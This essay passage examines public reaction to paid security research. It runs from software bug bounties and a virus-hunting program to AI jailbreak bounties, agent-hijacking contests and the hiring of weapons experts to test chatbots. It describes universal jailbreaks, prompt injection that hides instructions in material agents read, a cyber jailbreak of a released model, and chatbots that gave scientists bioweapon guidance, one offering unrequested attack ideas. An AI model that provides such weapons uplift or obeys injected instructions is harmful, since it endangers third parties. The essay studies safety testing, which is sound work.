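Most of these were objections to the payment. Microsoft welcomed the same reports when they were free, and some researchers agreed that they should be. When three well-known hackers launched a "No More Free Bugs" campaign in 2009, *Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) described an opposing camp who thought researchers had a moral obligation to hand over their findings for free. A year later, Google and Mozilla raised their bounties. iTnews' *Microsoft will not pay bounties to bug hunters* reported that Microsoft again declined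 to pay, saying it preferred to reward researchers in other ways.

Microsoft also had a plainer reason to refuse. Katie Moussouris, who created its bounty program, recalls in Luta Security's *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties* (2023) that the company was already getting several hundred thousand free reports a year. She calculated that paying $5,000 per bug across Windows, Office and Internet Explorer would cost less than $1.9 million, less than one emergency patch. That did not persuade executives who were paying nothing. They worried instead that brokers who bought flaws and passed them to Microsoft would keep them private for only 120 days. The executives agreed to pay for direct reports if Moussouris could show that more bugs were arriving through brokers with deadlines than directly from researchers. She needed at least two years of data, and eventually proved it for Internet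 Explorer.

In June 2013, Microsoft announced its first bounties, offering up to $100,000 for a new technique that defeated Windows's built-in protections, up to $50,000 for a defense to go with it, and up to $11,000 for critical flaws in a test version of Internet Explorer. The top prize was for methods that worked against a whole class of defenses, much as a universal jailbreak is worth more to an AI company than one that works on a single question. Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013) presented the payments as a way to protect customers by learning of flaws earlier. The browser offer lasted only 30 days because many brokers would not buy flaws in test software, so some researchers were holding them until the final release.

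In those 30 days Microsoft received 18 reports of medium or high severity and paid less than $28,000. This is Moussouris's account of her own success, and some of those flaws might have reached Microsoft anyway, but the company paid far less than an emergency patch would have cost. In the year to June 2023 it paid $13.8 million to more than 345 researchers, an average of nearly $40,000 each. According to CRN's *Microsoft* (2014), Moussouris told an audience in 2014 that the aim was to disrupt the black market in flaws, not to compete with it. This partly answers Mell, since a company does not have to outbid criminals to win over researchers who would rather not deal with them.

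The Pentagon, which had abandoned the terrorism market in a day, invited hackers to attack five of its public websites in 2016. It excluded its critical networks and admitted only registered, eligible participants. More than 1,400 people qualified, and they found 138 valid flaws. The program, "Hack the Pentagon," cost $150,000, or roughly $1,090 per flaw, and about half of the money went to the hackers. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, the Pentagon estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for comparable work, though it had no actual bill to compare. The repairs are harder to dispute than the savings. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, said in a statement published by the Belfer Center that a little more than a month after the pilot ended, the department had fixed all the flaws.

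Later that year, Uber used the language of bounties for a payment to hackers who had taken its data. Two hackers found a digital key Uber had left exposed and used it to copy the records of more than 50 million riders and 600,000 drivers. When they wrote to the company, the staff of its security chief, Joseph Sullivan, directed them to its bounty program, which paid at most $10,000. The Spokesman-Review reported that the hackers demanded six figures and threatened to release the data. Uber paid them $100,000. According to prosecutors quoted by Fortune (2022), Sullivan had the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements and told subordinates to tell people outside the security group that "this investigation does not exist". The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber.

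A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, his lawyer argued that Uber could change its own program at any time, even retroactively. "There is no bug bounty purity test," he said, according to Courthouse News's account of the hearing. One judge replied that changing the rules after the fact "does smell like a cover up". Sullivan also challenged the jury instructions, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and found that treating the hack as a bounty did not remove any illegality, according to Courthouse News's *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up*.

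Bug bounties survived the Uber scandal, partly because their supporters also condemned it. Moussouris said that Uber had used its bounty to cover up a breach. Legitimate schemes often require secrecy while a company repairs a flaw, but Uber was hiding a theft that had already happened, and its agreements misstated what the hackers had done.

### A hunt for unknown viruses

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a program to find animal viruses that might infect people. USAID planned to give a group led by Washington State University about $125 million over five years. Teams in up to 12 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America would collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, and the university expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. Researchers would then study which ones looked most dangerous, focusing on coronaviruses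 and the families that include Ebola and Nipah.

The best-known critic was Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opposed such work in the press and before a Senate subcommittee. He argued that most animal viruses will never cause a pandemic, and nobody knows which of them could, but laboratory tests would narrow the list. If researchers then published the genetic sequences of the most likely candidates, as they normally do, thousands of people with the right training could make those viruses. Any one of them might take centuries to cause a pandemic naturally, if it ever did, but a malicious person could release several at once. Esvelt therefore considered a credible list of pandemic viruses a weapon in itself, even if every scientist involved meant well and no sample escaped from a laboratory.

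Other scientists doubted that the work would be very useful. In a 2018 article in *Nature*, the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that there are far too many animal viruses for anyone to predict which will spread among people. They wanted the money spent instead on watching for new infections in people who live close to wildlife.

Supporters replied that animals will keep infecting people whether or not anyone looks for viruses. They argued that knowing which viruses were circulating, and where, would let countries monitor the riskiest places and start developing tests and vaccines earlier. The program would also train local laboratory staff, and USAID said it would not fund experiments that made viruses more dangerous. An earlier USAID program, PREDICT, had found around a thousand new viruses in about a decade and trained laboratory staff in dozens of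 countries. But it did not prevent COVID-19, and critics took this as evidence that discovering viruses does little to stop them. That conclusion is too strong, because one missed virus can't show that the approach never works, but supporters still couldn't point to a pandemic the program had stopped.

The *BMJ* reported in September 2023 that USAID had ended DEEP VZN early, after scientists, members of Congress and some administration officials raised concerns about safety. The dispute was mostly about the research itself, not the money. Esvelt's argument would be just as strong if the virologists worked for free. He was also predicting harm to third parties, so his opponents could not fairly dismiss his argument as squeamishness.

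### Paying volunteers to catch a disease

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to see how a disease develops or whether a vaccine works. The volunteers take a risk to produce knowledge that mostly helps other people, and researchers usually pay them. The debate about these payments has largely been over how large they should be.

International guidelines for health research warn against payments so large that people take part "against their better judgment". Ethics committees have often concluded that researchers should pay volunteers for their time and expenses but not for the risk. As a result, a volunteer in a dangerous study may earn no more than one in a safe study of the same length.

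In 2020 Olivia Grimwade, Julian Savulescu and other ethicists and scientists proposed paying volunteers in challenge trials for risk as well as for time, pain and inconvenience. The members of the British public they surveyed thought volunteers should get about three times the minimum wage, plus extra for risk. Experts in challenge trials favored more than double the minimum wage but were divided about paying for risk.

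One of the group's suggested methods multiplies the chance of death by the value that governments place on preventing a death. British transport planners were then using a figure of roughly £2 million, so a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 would add

£2,000,000 × 1/10,000 = £200

to the payment. That is small next to the pay for two or three weeks in isolation. By this method, a very large payment for risk would be a sign that the trial was too dangerous to run.

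The economists Sandro Ambuehl, Axel Ockenfels and Alvin Roth largely agreed with the proposal. They argued that volunteers perform a service, and that people who do risky work elsewhere usually expect higher pay for it. In 2021, a group led by the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch reached a similar view by separating three purposes of payment: refunding expenses, compensating people for time and burdens, and attracting enough volunteers. They saw no need for special pay rules just because a study infects people. If an ethics committee has approved a trial's risks as reasonable, paying volunteers less does not make them safer.

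In 2021, researchers in London gave the COVID-19 virus to 36 healthy young adults in the first challenge trial of the disease. The volunteers received around £4,500 for a stay of about 17 days and a year of follow-up visits. Spread over every hour of the stay, that is about £11 an hour, a little above the minimum wage and well below the triple rate that the public favored. The people surveyed may not have meant to include hours of sleep, however. Eighteen volunteers became infected, and none had a serious adverse event. The study did not provoke a backlash against payment, and challenge trials have continued.

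Challenge trials have run into more trouble when they put outsiders at risk. In 2017 an ethics panel convened for US government researchers advised against an early trial that would have infected volunteers with Zika. One of its main worries, which higher pay for volunteers could not have addressed, was that they might pass the virus to sexual partners and so harm a fetus.

### What separated the survivors from the failures

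Four differences might explain why some of these schemes survived: whether anyone could fix what they found, whether the flaw was the payer's own, whether anyone seemed to profit from disaster, and how quickly they could show a benefit.

| Scheme | Could someone fix what it found? | Did the payer own the flaw? | Did anyone seem to profit from disaster? | How soon could it show a benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
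| Terrorism market (collapsed) | Sometimes, if a warning came in time | No | Yes | Within months, had it opened |
| Software bounties (survived) | Usually | Usually | No | Within weeks |
| DEEP VZN (collapsed) | Not directly | No | Not obviously | Years, if ever |
| Challenge trials (survived) | Not the disease, but doctors could monitor and treat the volunteers | No | No | Within months |

The most natural explanation for the terrorism market's fate is that people objected to profit from disaster. Roth quotes a 1911 opinion by the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, which held that insuring a stranger's life gives the policyholder "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". Anyone holding a contract that paid out if Arafat was assassinated would have had the same interest. The trader on the other side would have gained if he lived, but the senators focused on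 those who would profit from attacks. Even so, profit from death doesn't always provoke an outcry. Roth points out that companies selling annuities, which pay customers an income for life, also gain when those customers die early. The explanation also fits DEEP VZN poorly, since nobody accused its scientists of hoping for a pandemic.

The virus program's weakness was that nobody could fix what it found. When a hacker reports a flaw to Microsoft, the company can write a patch and send it to its customers, which makes the report much less useful to a criminal. A newly discovered virus has no patch, and even if it prompts work on a vaccine, its genetic sequence can stay dangerous for as long as most people lack immunity. The lack of a fix fits the contrast with software well, but it does not explain the terrorism market, whose forecasts might have helped the police prevent an attack.

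Whether the payer owns the product seems to matter less than one might expect. In 2006 Mell objected that iDefense was paying for flaws in somebody else's products, a complaint that doesn't apply to a company paying for flaws in its own software. Yet iDefense and other brokers stayed in business without owning the software, and their deadlines helped persuade Microsoft to start paying. No one owns the diseases in challenge trials either. The payer needs a way to get the finding to someone who can act on it, and owning the product is only the simplest way.

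Quick results clearly helped the software bounties. Within weeks, Microsoft and the Pentagon could report how many flaws they had found and what each had cost, while after a decade PREDICT's supporters could not name a pandemic it had prevented. The terrorism market would also have produced results quickly, since its contracts would have expired every quarter, but its opponents stopped it before the first trade, so its forecasts were never tested.

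A rival explanation is that lawmakers could threaten the budgets of the terrorism market and DEEP VZN, but not Microsoft's. That can't be the full explanation, because public money also paid for Hack the Pentagon and the British COVID-19 trial. Timing may have mattered too, since Wyden and Dorgan criticized the terrorism market less than two years after the September 11 attacks, and USAID launched DEEP VZN during a pandemic that some people blamed on a laboratory.

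Four hand-picked cases can suggest explanations like these but cannot prove them. Four features that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so four cases leave at least 12 combinations unobserved. The cases are also all famous, which excludes schemes that failed without public dispute or succeeded unnoticed.

The Uber case allows a narrower comparison, between what the hackers did and what they could have done with the same flaw at the same company. If they had reported the exposed key without using it, Uber could have fixed the weakness and might have paid them a bounty of up to $10,000 under its published rules. Instead, they copied the records and then threatened to release them. Sullivan bought their silence with a payment that was also called a bounty, and hid the theft from a regulator.

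## Has paying for jailbreaks provoked a public backlash?

AI companies have offered cash for jailbreaks since at least 2024, and several of the offers have concerned chemical or biological weapons. The offers have drawn plenty of complaints, but most critics want the companies to pay more, disclose more, or stop judging their own safeguards. Almost none say that the work is wrong or that nobody should pay for it.

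### What the schemes asked for and what they paid

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. Invited testers attacked an unreleased safeguard made of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions with a single method. None succeeded, and according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, nobody got answers to more than five. The result somewhat overstates the safeguard's strength, because this prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

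In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demo of an improved version, challenging anyone to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The demo opened without prizes, but two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid both prizes and gave the other two entrants $25,000 between them, for a total of $55,000.

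The money may have attracted better attackers, but people were also learning as the week went on, so we can't tell from the demo what the prizes achieved. The demo does come close to one of the tests for repugnance, because Anthropic offered the same task first unpaid and then paid. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, and no notable protest seems to have followed, though this was an obvious time to complain if adding cash to a hunt for chemical weapons answers offended people.

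In May, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for jailbreaks of another unreleased safeguard. By 2026 it was offering up to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

OpenAI's first biological bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten biological and chemical questions. A team that answered all ten using several prompts could win $10,000. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes. In April 2026 OpenAI cut the questions to five, all biological, and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. In July it made the program permanent and doubled the main reward. None of these announcements named a winner of an earlier round.

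Other organizations pay people to break models that belong to someone else. HackAPrompt, a public contest, asked entrants in 2023 to make models print a fixed, harmless phrase. Its second edition, in 2025, added a track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The security company Gray Swan runs similar contests on an online platform called the Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's largest competition yet, with $300,000 in prizes sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants had to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, and the task involved no weapons questions. Mozilla's 0DIN program buys jailbreaks from researchers at prices based on severity and impact.

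| Scheme | Date | Task | Top reward | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited testers | August 2024 | Ten forbidden weapons questions | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic, public demo | February 2025 | Eight chemical weapons questions | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid to four entrants |
| Anthropic, invited testers | May 2025 | Weapons questions, unreleased safeguard | $25,000 | Succeeded within days by a bounty on Claude Opus 4 |
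| Anthropic, invited testers | By 2026 | Set biological questions | $35,000 | None announced |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | No winner named |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | September 2025 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | No winner named |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Five biological questions | $25,000 | Became the permanent program |
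| OpenAI, permanent program | July 2026 | Company's biological challenge | $50,000 | None announced |
| HackAPrompt | 2023 and 2025 | Fixed phrases; weapons track added in 2025 | Shared prizes | Over 600,000 prompts in 2023 |
| Gray Swan Arena | October 2026 | Hijacking AI agents | Share of $300,000 | Final attacks released by November 2 |
| 0DIN | Ongoing | Jailbreaks and related flaws | Depends on severity | Held 11 jailbreaks for one Anthropic model in June 2026 |

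### Coverage without approval

Most press reports only reported the terms of the bounties. The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* gave the targets and the $15,000 reward for the 2024 bounty without judging the offer. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* explained that answers to the five questions could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but quoted no critics. Its only hint of unease was a remark that biosafety was probably an even more sensitive subject for OpenAI now that the company also supplied the Pentagon.

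Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) presented the $50,000 bounty as an opportunity for local talent, telling readers that they could apply but that selection was not guaranteed. A general newspaper would be unlikely to advertise work that it expected to shock its readers. But the notice is weak evidence of approval, because a short piece about applying for a bounty gives people little reason to discuss whether the bounty should be offered.

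Kahn's article on Gray Swan is friendlier, and presents jailbreaking almost as a sport. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and about 15,000 people joined the contest's online community. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience. The friendly tone is weak evidence about biological bounties, because the public contest Kahn described was about hijacked agents.

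Some experts have approved of the testing itself. Alex Robey, who had built his own jailbreak defense, said of Anthropic's 2024 work, "It's rare to see evaluations done at this scale," according to SecurityInfoWatch. He was praising the size of the test and the strength of the safeguard, so someone could agree with him and still think that Anthropic should have used salaried staff.

### What the critics objected to

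The liveliest argument about OpenAI's April 2026 bounty was among programmers on a technology forum. A few joked about a company collecting ways to make weapons of mass destruction, and one worried that applying would put an ordinary person on a list of dangerous people. None clearly argued that hunting for biological jailbreaks was immoral, or that OpenAI should find people to do it for free. Several doubted that the risk was real and called the bounty marketing.

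Many thought $25,000 was far too little. One said a small cryptocurrency company had paid much more for a similar challenge. Others complained that only the first winner would collect the full prize, so a hundred people might find flaws and ninety-nine of them get nothing.

Some arithmetic makes the complaint easier to judge. Suppose a tester values her time at $100 an hour and expects to spend 40 hours on the challenge. Her effort costs $4,000, so a $25,000 prize is worth pursuing for the money only if her chance of winning is above

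$4,000 / $25,000 = 16%

With the reward at $50,000, she needs an 8 percent chance of winning it. Even that may be optimistic. None of Anthropic's 183 testers in 2024 found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic later reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its next generation of classifiers hadn't produced one either. OpenAI's safeguards might be easier to beat, but a tester can't know that before she applies. Even the comparatively generous public demo paid only about $15 per hour its more serious participants spent, and most of them won nothing.

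OpenAI doubled the reward less than three months after the April announcement, though it did not say it was responding to complaints. The new reward compares better with OpenAI's ordinary security bounties than the $172,000 maximum suggests. According to Pogorelec, critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT normally earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and only exceptional ones qualify for up to $100,000 before bonuses. The reward for a universal biological jailbreak is now between those two amounts.

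People who object to low pay are objecting to the payment, but their objection doesn't fit repugnance well. Someone who thinks $25,000 is an insult does not want the authorities to ban the deal, and would presumably be content with a large enough increase. The vaccine respondents whom Ambuehl and colleagues called "ethicists" had the opposite worry, that a large sum would push people into a bad choice. Hardly anyone seems to have said this about jailbreak hunters, perhaps because they risk wasting their time rather than damaging their health.

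Secrecy bothered the forum's users about as much as the money did. OpenAI requires a nondisclosure agreement, and several people pointed out that a tester whose claim OpenAI rejected would still be unable to publish it. This makes the low pay worse, because security researchers often accept modest rewards when publishing a finding will build their reputation, and a tester who can't publish can gain only the prize.

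The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes a broader complaint about OpenAI's bounties: "There's no transparency for what has and hasn't been accepted and why." It recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, leaving out whatever would help an attacker. Anthropic partly did this after its public demo by naming the winners and describing how it had judged them. The essay also calls for higher rewards, easier entry and coverage of more kinds of flaw. It is the most detailed criticism of these schemes, but it argues for expanding them, and it attracted no comments.

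### Companies as judges of their own safeguards

The company running a bounty usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and it has reasons to prefer that the answer be no. If an attack succeeds, the company has to pay the prize and suffers some embarrassment, whereas after a failed attack it can say that experts tried hard and got nowhere. One forum user predicted that OpenAI would use its bounty to make that claim.

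Much depended on judgment in Anthropic's demo. An automated grader, itself a version of Claude, compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether it contained enough harmful detail. Anthropic later found that the grader had declined to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and about 10 percent on the fourth question. Regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of all submissions. Anthropic published these errors and regraded the work of two people who had reached the last question without passing it. People then decided which of the four complete solutions counted as universal. This was harder to judge than anything the grader had assessed, and up to $20,000 depended on it.

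iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported on December 5 that a security researcher, writing in *IEEE Spectrum*, had accused the company of ignoring a working jailbreak. The researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had described seven ways past the safeguards of various models, including two that worked on Claude. Anthropic marked those two "resolved", but the researcher later tried one again, found that the same prompts still worked, and then got no answer from the company. The account doesn't mention a bounty, and "resolved" may have meant only that someone closed the report. Still, a tester who has signed away her right to publish depends entirely on the company taking her report seriously.

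In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a partial remedy by publishing a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero regardless of the other factors. The judge may raise the level above the calculated score but may not lower it, which makes it harder to dismiss an awkward finding. But the company would still assign the underlying scores, and the partners helping to draft the scale include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI themselves. Anthropic asked for outside criticism of the draft.

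### The jailbreak that did cause alarm

Anthropic had a pressing reason to want an agreed scale. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality quickly. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

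This is the strongest public reaction to any jailbreak so far, and payment had little to do with it. The government feared that the method would harm third parties by helping attackers. Nobody seems to have objected to Amazon's researchers looking for the method or to what they earned.

Anthropic replied that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. It found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

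Independent experts were mostly angry at the government. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote, "This whole situation is such a mess," and feared that officials without technical knowledge would ban any model able to help people secure their code. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bounty program, to read the White House's report on the jailbreak. She did so unpaid, and also criticized the government's reaction.

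Afterwards, Anthropic planned a program on HackerOne, a bounty platform, through which researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's announcements did not state a reward. The company probably did not fear public disgust at jailbreak hunting, since it publicly invited more of it then.

But the suspension gives critics of secrecy a better argument. A single report helped take a company's best models off the market for more than two weeks. Companies that remember this will want the next jailbreak reported privately and will be tempted to rate it as minor.

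### Why Google does not pay for jailbreaks

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues from its AI bounty in October 2025 because it did not consider a reward program the right way to handle them. Google cited a practical concern, not distaste. These problems are difficult to fix. An engineer can often trace an ordinary security flaw to a few lines of code and repair it, but a jailbreak exploits tendencies spread throughout a model, and blocking one wording may leave many similar ones that work.

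Google still encourages people to report these problems without pay, so it does not object to people finding them. By then it had also paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. Its reward rules cover some results of prompt injection, such as an AI system taking a harmful action on an attacker's instructions. Google DeepMind also helped fund the Gray Swan prizes, which reward people for hijacking agents, so the company probably does not find such payments repugnant.

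An older rule reflects a different concern, uplift, or how much an AI product adds to someone's ability to do harm. Google (2023) would not pay for using an AI product to do harm that was already possible with other tools, including getting a harmful answer that anyone could find online. Anthropic's severity scale has a similar rule. Both companies would rather not pay for a shocking answer that doesn't help anyone do harm.

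Google is right that buying jailbreaks one at a time won't make a model secure, though a company can sometimes stop a particular jailbreak quickly. In the Fable case, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. But 0DIN said that it already held eleven other jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the Amazon one made headlines, and the complaint in *IEEE Spectrum* suggests that even a "resolved" method can still work. Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that they pay mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are rare and reveal weaknesses in a whole safeguard.

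In the previous section, the main weakness of hunting for unknown viruses seemed to be the lack of a fix. Jailbreaks fall between viruses and software flaws in how easily they can be fixed. A model's owner can change, restrict or withdraw it, which nobody can do with a virus in a bat, but the owner can't count on a patch to stop a jailbreak permanently.

### Too many reports

Bounties for ordinary software have a different problem, which is that AI can produce a plausible report of a security flaw in seconds, whether or not the flaw exists, and a person then has to check it. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reported in July 2026 that GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, had split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one.

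The volunteers behind curl, a free tool that moves data across the internet, went further and ended their cash bounty in January 2026. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, wanted to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports. In earlier years more than 15 percent of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. The bounty had not changed, but volunteers had to read more than 20 reports to find each real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

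Stenberg's reasons for ending curl's payments were practical, not moral. The project still wanted the reports, but the money attracted people who took up more of its time than they saved. Companies with larger staffs can keep paying, and OpenAI raised its ordinary security bounties in November, adding bonuses for high-quality reports.

Jailbreak bounties are less exposed to this problem in one respect. A company can run a submitted prompt and see what the model does, whereas a claimed software flaw may take hours to reproduce. But judging whether an answer to a biological question is accurate and dangerous is slower and takes an expert. The Effective Altruism Forum essay proposes having AI grade entries so that companies could admit more people, though Anthropic's experience with its own grader suggests that someone would need to check the results.

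The large number of submissions also gives companies a practical reason to invite only testers they trust. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its bounty was invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. A closed scheme is therefore not good evidence that a company is trying to avoid public disapproval.

### How much does the quiet prove?

No legislator, petition or organized campaign appears to have targeted a jailbreak bounty. The terrorism market, by contrast, closed within a day of two senators denouncing it. Since July 2025, OpenAI has used a public web page to offer money for ways to bypass its biological safeguards. Most complaints have come from people who might have taken part and wanted better terms.

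But those are the people most likely to have noticed. The forum's users follow technology closely, and many of them know what a jailbreak sells for, so they are probably much less likely than the average voter to be shocked that people are paid for them. Most of the press coverage appeared in technology outlets, whose readers already know about bug bounties. Anyone who found the work repellent presumably didn't apply to be a tester, and the testers who know the most have signed agreements not to talk.

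The public has also had little to react to. OpenAI has announced no winner, so nobody has had to picture a particular person receiving $50,000 for getting a model to explain something terrible. Anthropic's public demo is better evidence, because thousands of people took part, the questions were about chemical weapons, and the company announced who won and what it paid. But the demo used an older and much weaker model, and few people outside the field have probably heard of it.

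A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the public would tolerate biological bounties or widely dislike them. If the public would dislike them, perhaps there was a 30 percent chance that a visible campaign would have started by now, given how few people know about the bounties. If the public would tolerate them, perhaps the chance was 2 percent. The quiet then has a probability of 98 percent under tolerance and 70 percent under dislike, so the chance that the public would tolerate the bounties rises from 50 percent to

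0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

If the bounties had received heavy national coverage, a widely disliked scheme might have had a 90 percent chance of provoking a campaign. The absence of a campaign would then have raised the probability that the bounties are not widely disliked to about 91 percent. These inputs are guesses, but the gap between the two estimates comes almost entirely from how many people have heard of the bounties.

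## Why does hiring experts to test for weapons risks draw objections?

Two job advertisements caused more public alarm in March 2026 than any jailbreak bounty had. Anthropic was seeking a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives at $245,000 to $285,000 a year, and OpenAI was seeking a researcher on biological and chemical risks for up to $455,000. In April the New York Times reported that scientists hired by AI companies to test chatbots were disturbed by some of the answers.

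In both cases, a company paid people who understand weapons to find out how its models might help someone who wants a weapon. Hardly anyone complained about the pay, although it seems a natural target for repugnance. The scientists who were disturbed did not ask the companies to stop testing.

### The job advertisements

Anthropic posted its advertisement on LinkedIn about a week before March 18, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years experience required* (2026). Many people first saw it on X, where some assumed it was a joke. Mashable's *Anthropic is looking for a weapons and explosives expert* (2026) reported that others thought of Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the *Terminator* films that accidentally creates Skynet, a murderous AI.

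The job was defensive. The duties in Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) include designing tests of what information models can provide about such weapons, checking users' conversations for violations of the company's rules, and responding quickly to dangerous requests. Applicants needed at least five years' experience in defending against chemical weapons or explosives, as well as knowledge of dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. A spokesperson told Mashable that Anthropic prohibits using its products to develop weapons, and that the new employee would join the team responsible for preventing misuse.

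The Jerusalem Post reported warnings that efforts to harden models could expose them to more weapons data during training and testing, even if developers told the models not to use it. It also noted that there is "no international treaty or comparable global framework" for the use of AI in connection with chemical or radiological weapons, and that researchers had questioned whether it was safe to trust AI systems with such information in the meantime. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of chemical weapons by any means, but it has no rules for testing chatbots.

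Silicon Canals had a different complaint. It conceded that hiring experts looked responsible, but contrasted the advertisements with the companies' involvement in military systems. That is an objection to a company's other customers, and someone who holds it would probably not object if a company that refused military work hired a chemist.

Did people calm down once they understood the job? Nobody seems to have polled them before and after, so the best evidence comes from journalists who read the full description. One of them had written about the same advertisement two months before the alarm. Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, was relieved to find that the employee would be trying to stop models from making bombs easier to build. But the relief led straight to another worry, which was whether that danger had suddenly become more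 pressing. (When he asked Claude to help him find similar jobs, its safeguards blocked the request until he narrowed the search.)

Konrad's reaction makes sense. Anthropic's explanation rebuts the idea that the company is building weapons, but it also shows that the company thinks its models might help somebody else build them. A reader who fully believes the explanation could end up more worried about AI than before.

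Other coverage was calmer. Semafor's headline, *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), included the job's purpose. By July, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 "very scary" openings at Anthropic, covering harms from explosives to nuclear weapons, and presented them as a sign that the company was spending money on the dangers it warned about. This coverage is only weak evidence of public opinion, because journalists have to read the job description, while someone who saw a screenshot on X may never have learned what the job was.

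The advertisement attracted little attention in January, even though its title and salary were the same as in March. Between those months, Anthropic had a public fight with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the United States used systems that included Claude in its attack on Iran. Readers in March may therefore have been quicker to connect Anthropic with weapons. Somebody with a large following may also have happened to post the advertisement in March.

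A vaguer job title would probably have caused less alarm, but Anthropic told Axios that it names the exact harm because it needs to attract people with the right expertise. The company had already relisted the chemical weapons job in late April with the same title and salary, so the reaction in March had evidently not persuaded it to soften the title.

### What the hired scientists saw

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* begins with David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot told him how to make a dangerous microbe more harmful and how to use it in an attack. Relman was used to thinking about such things, but the chatbot offered ideas he had not asked for, with a "deviousness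 and cunning that I just found chilling", and he went for a walk to clear his head.

The company added some safeguards after Relman's tests, but he thought they were too weak. He could not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who opposed the virus-hunting program DEEP VZN, has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen capable of causing mass death, and it gave accurate instructions. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague carried them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks. For the Times article he supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that he considered dangerous, and held back others he thought too dangerous to share. He thinks the companies depend on people like him: "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them,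 they can't fix." He also wants them to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users.

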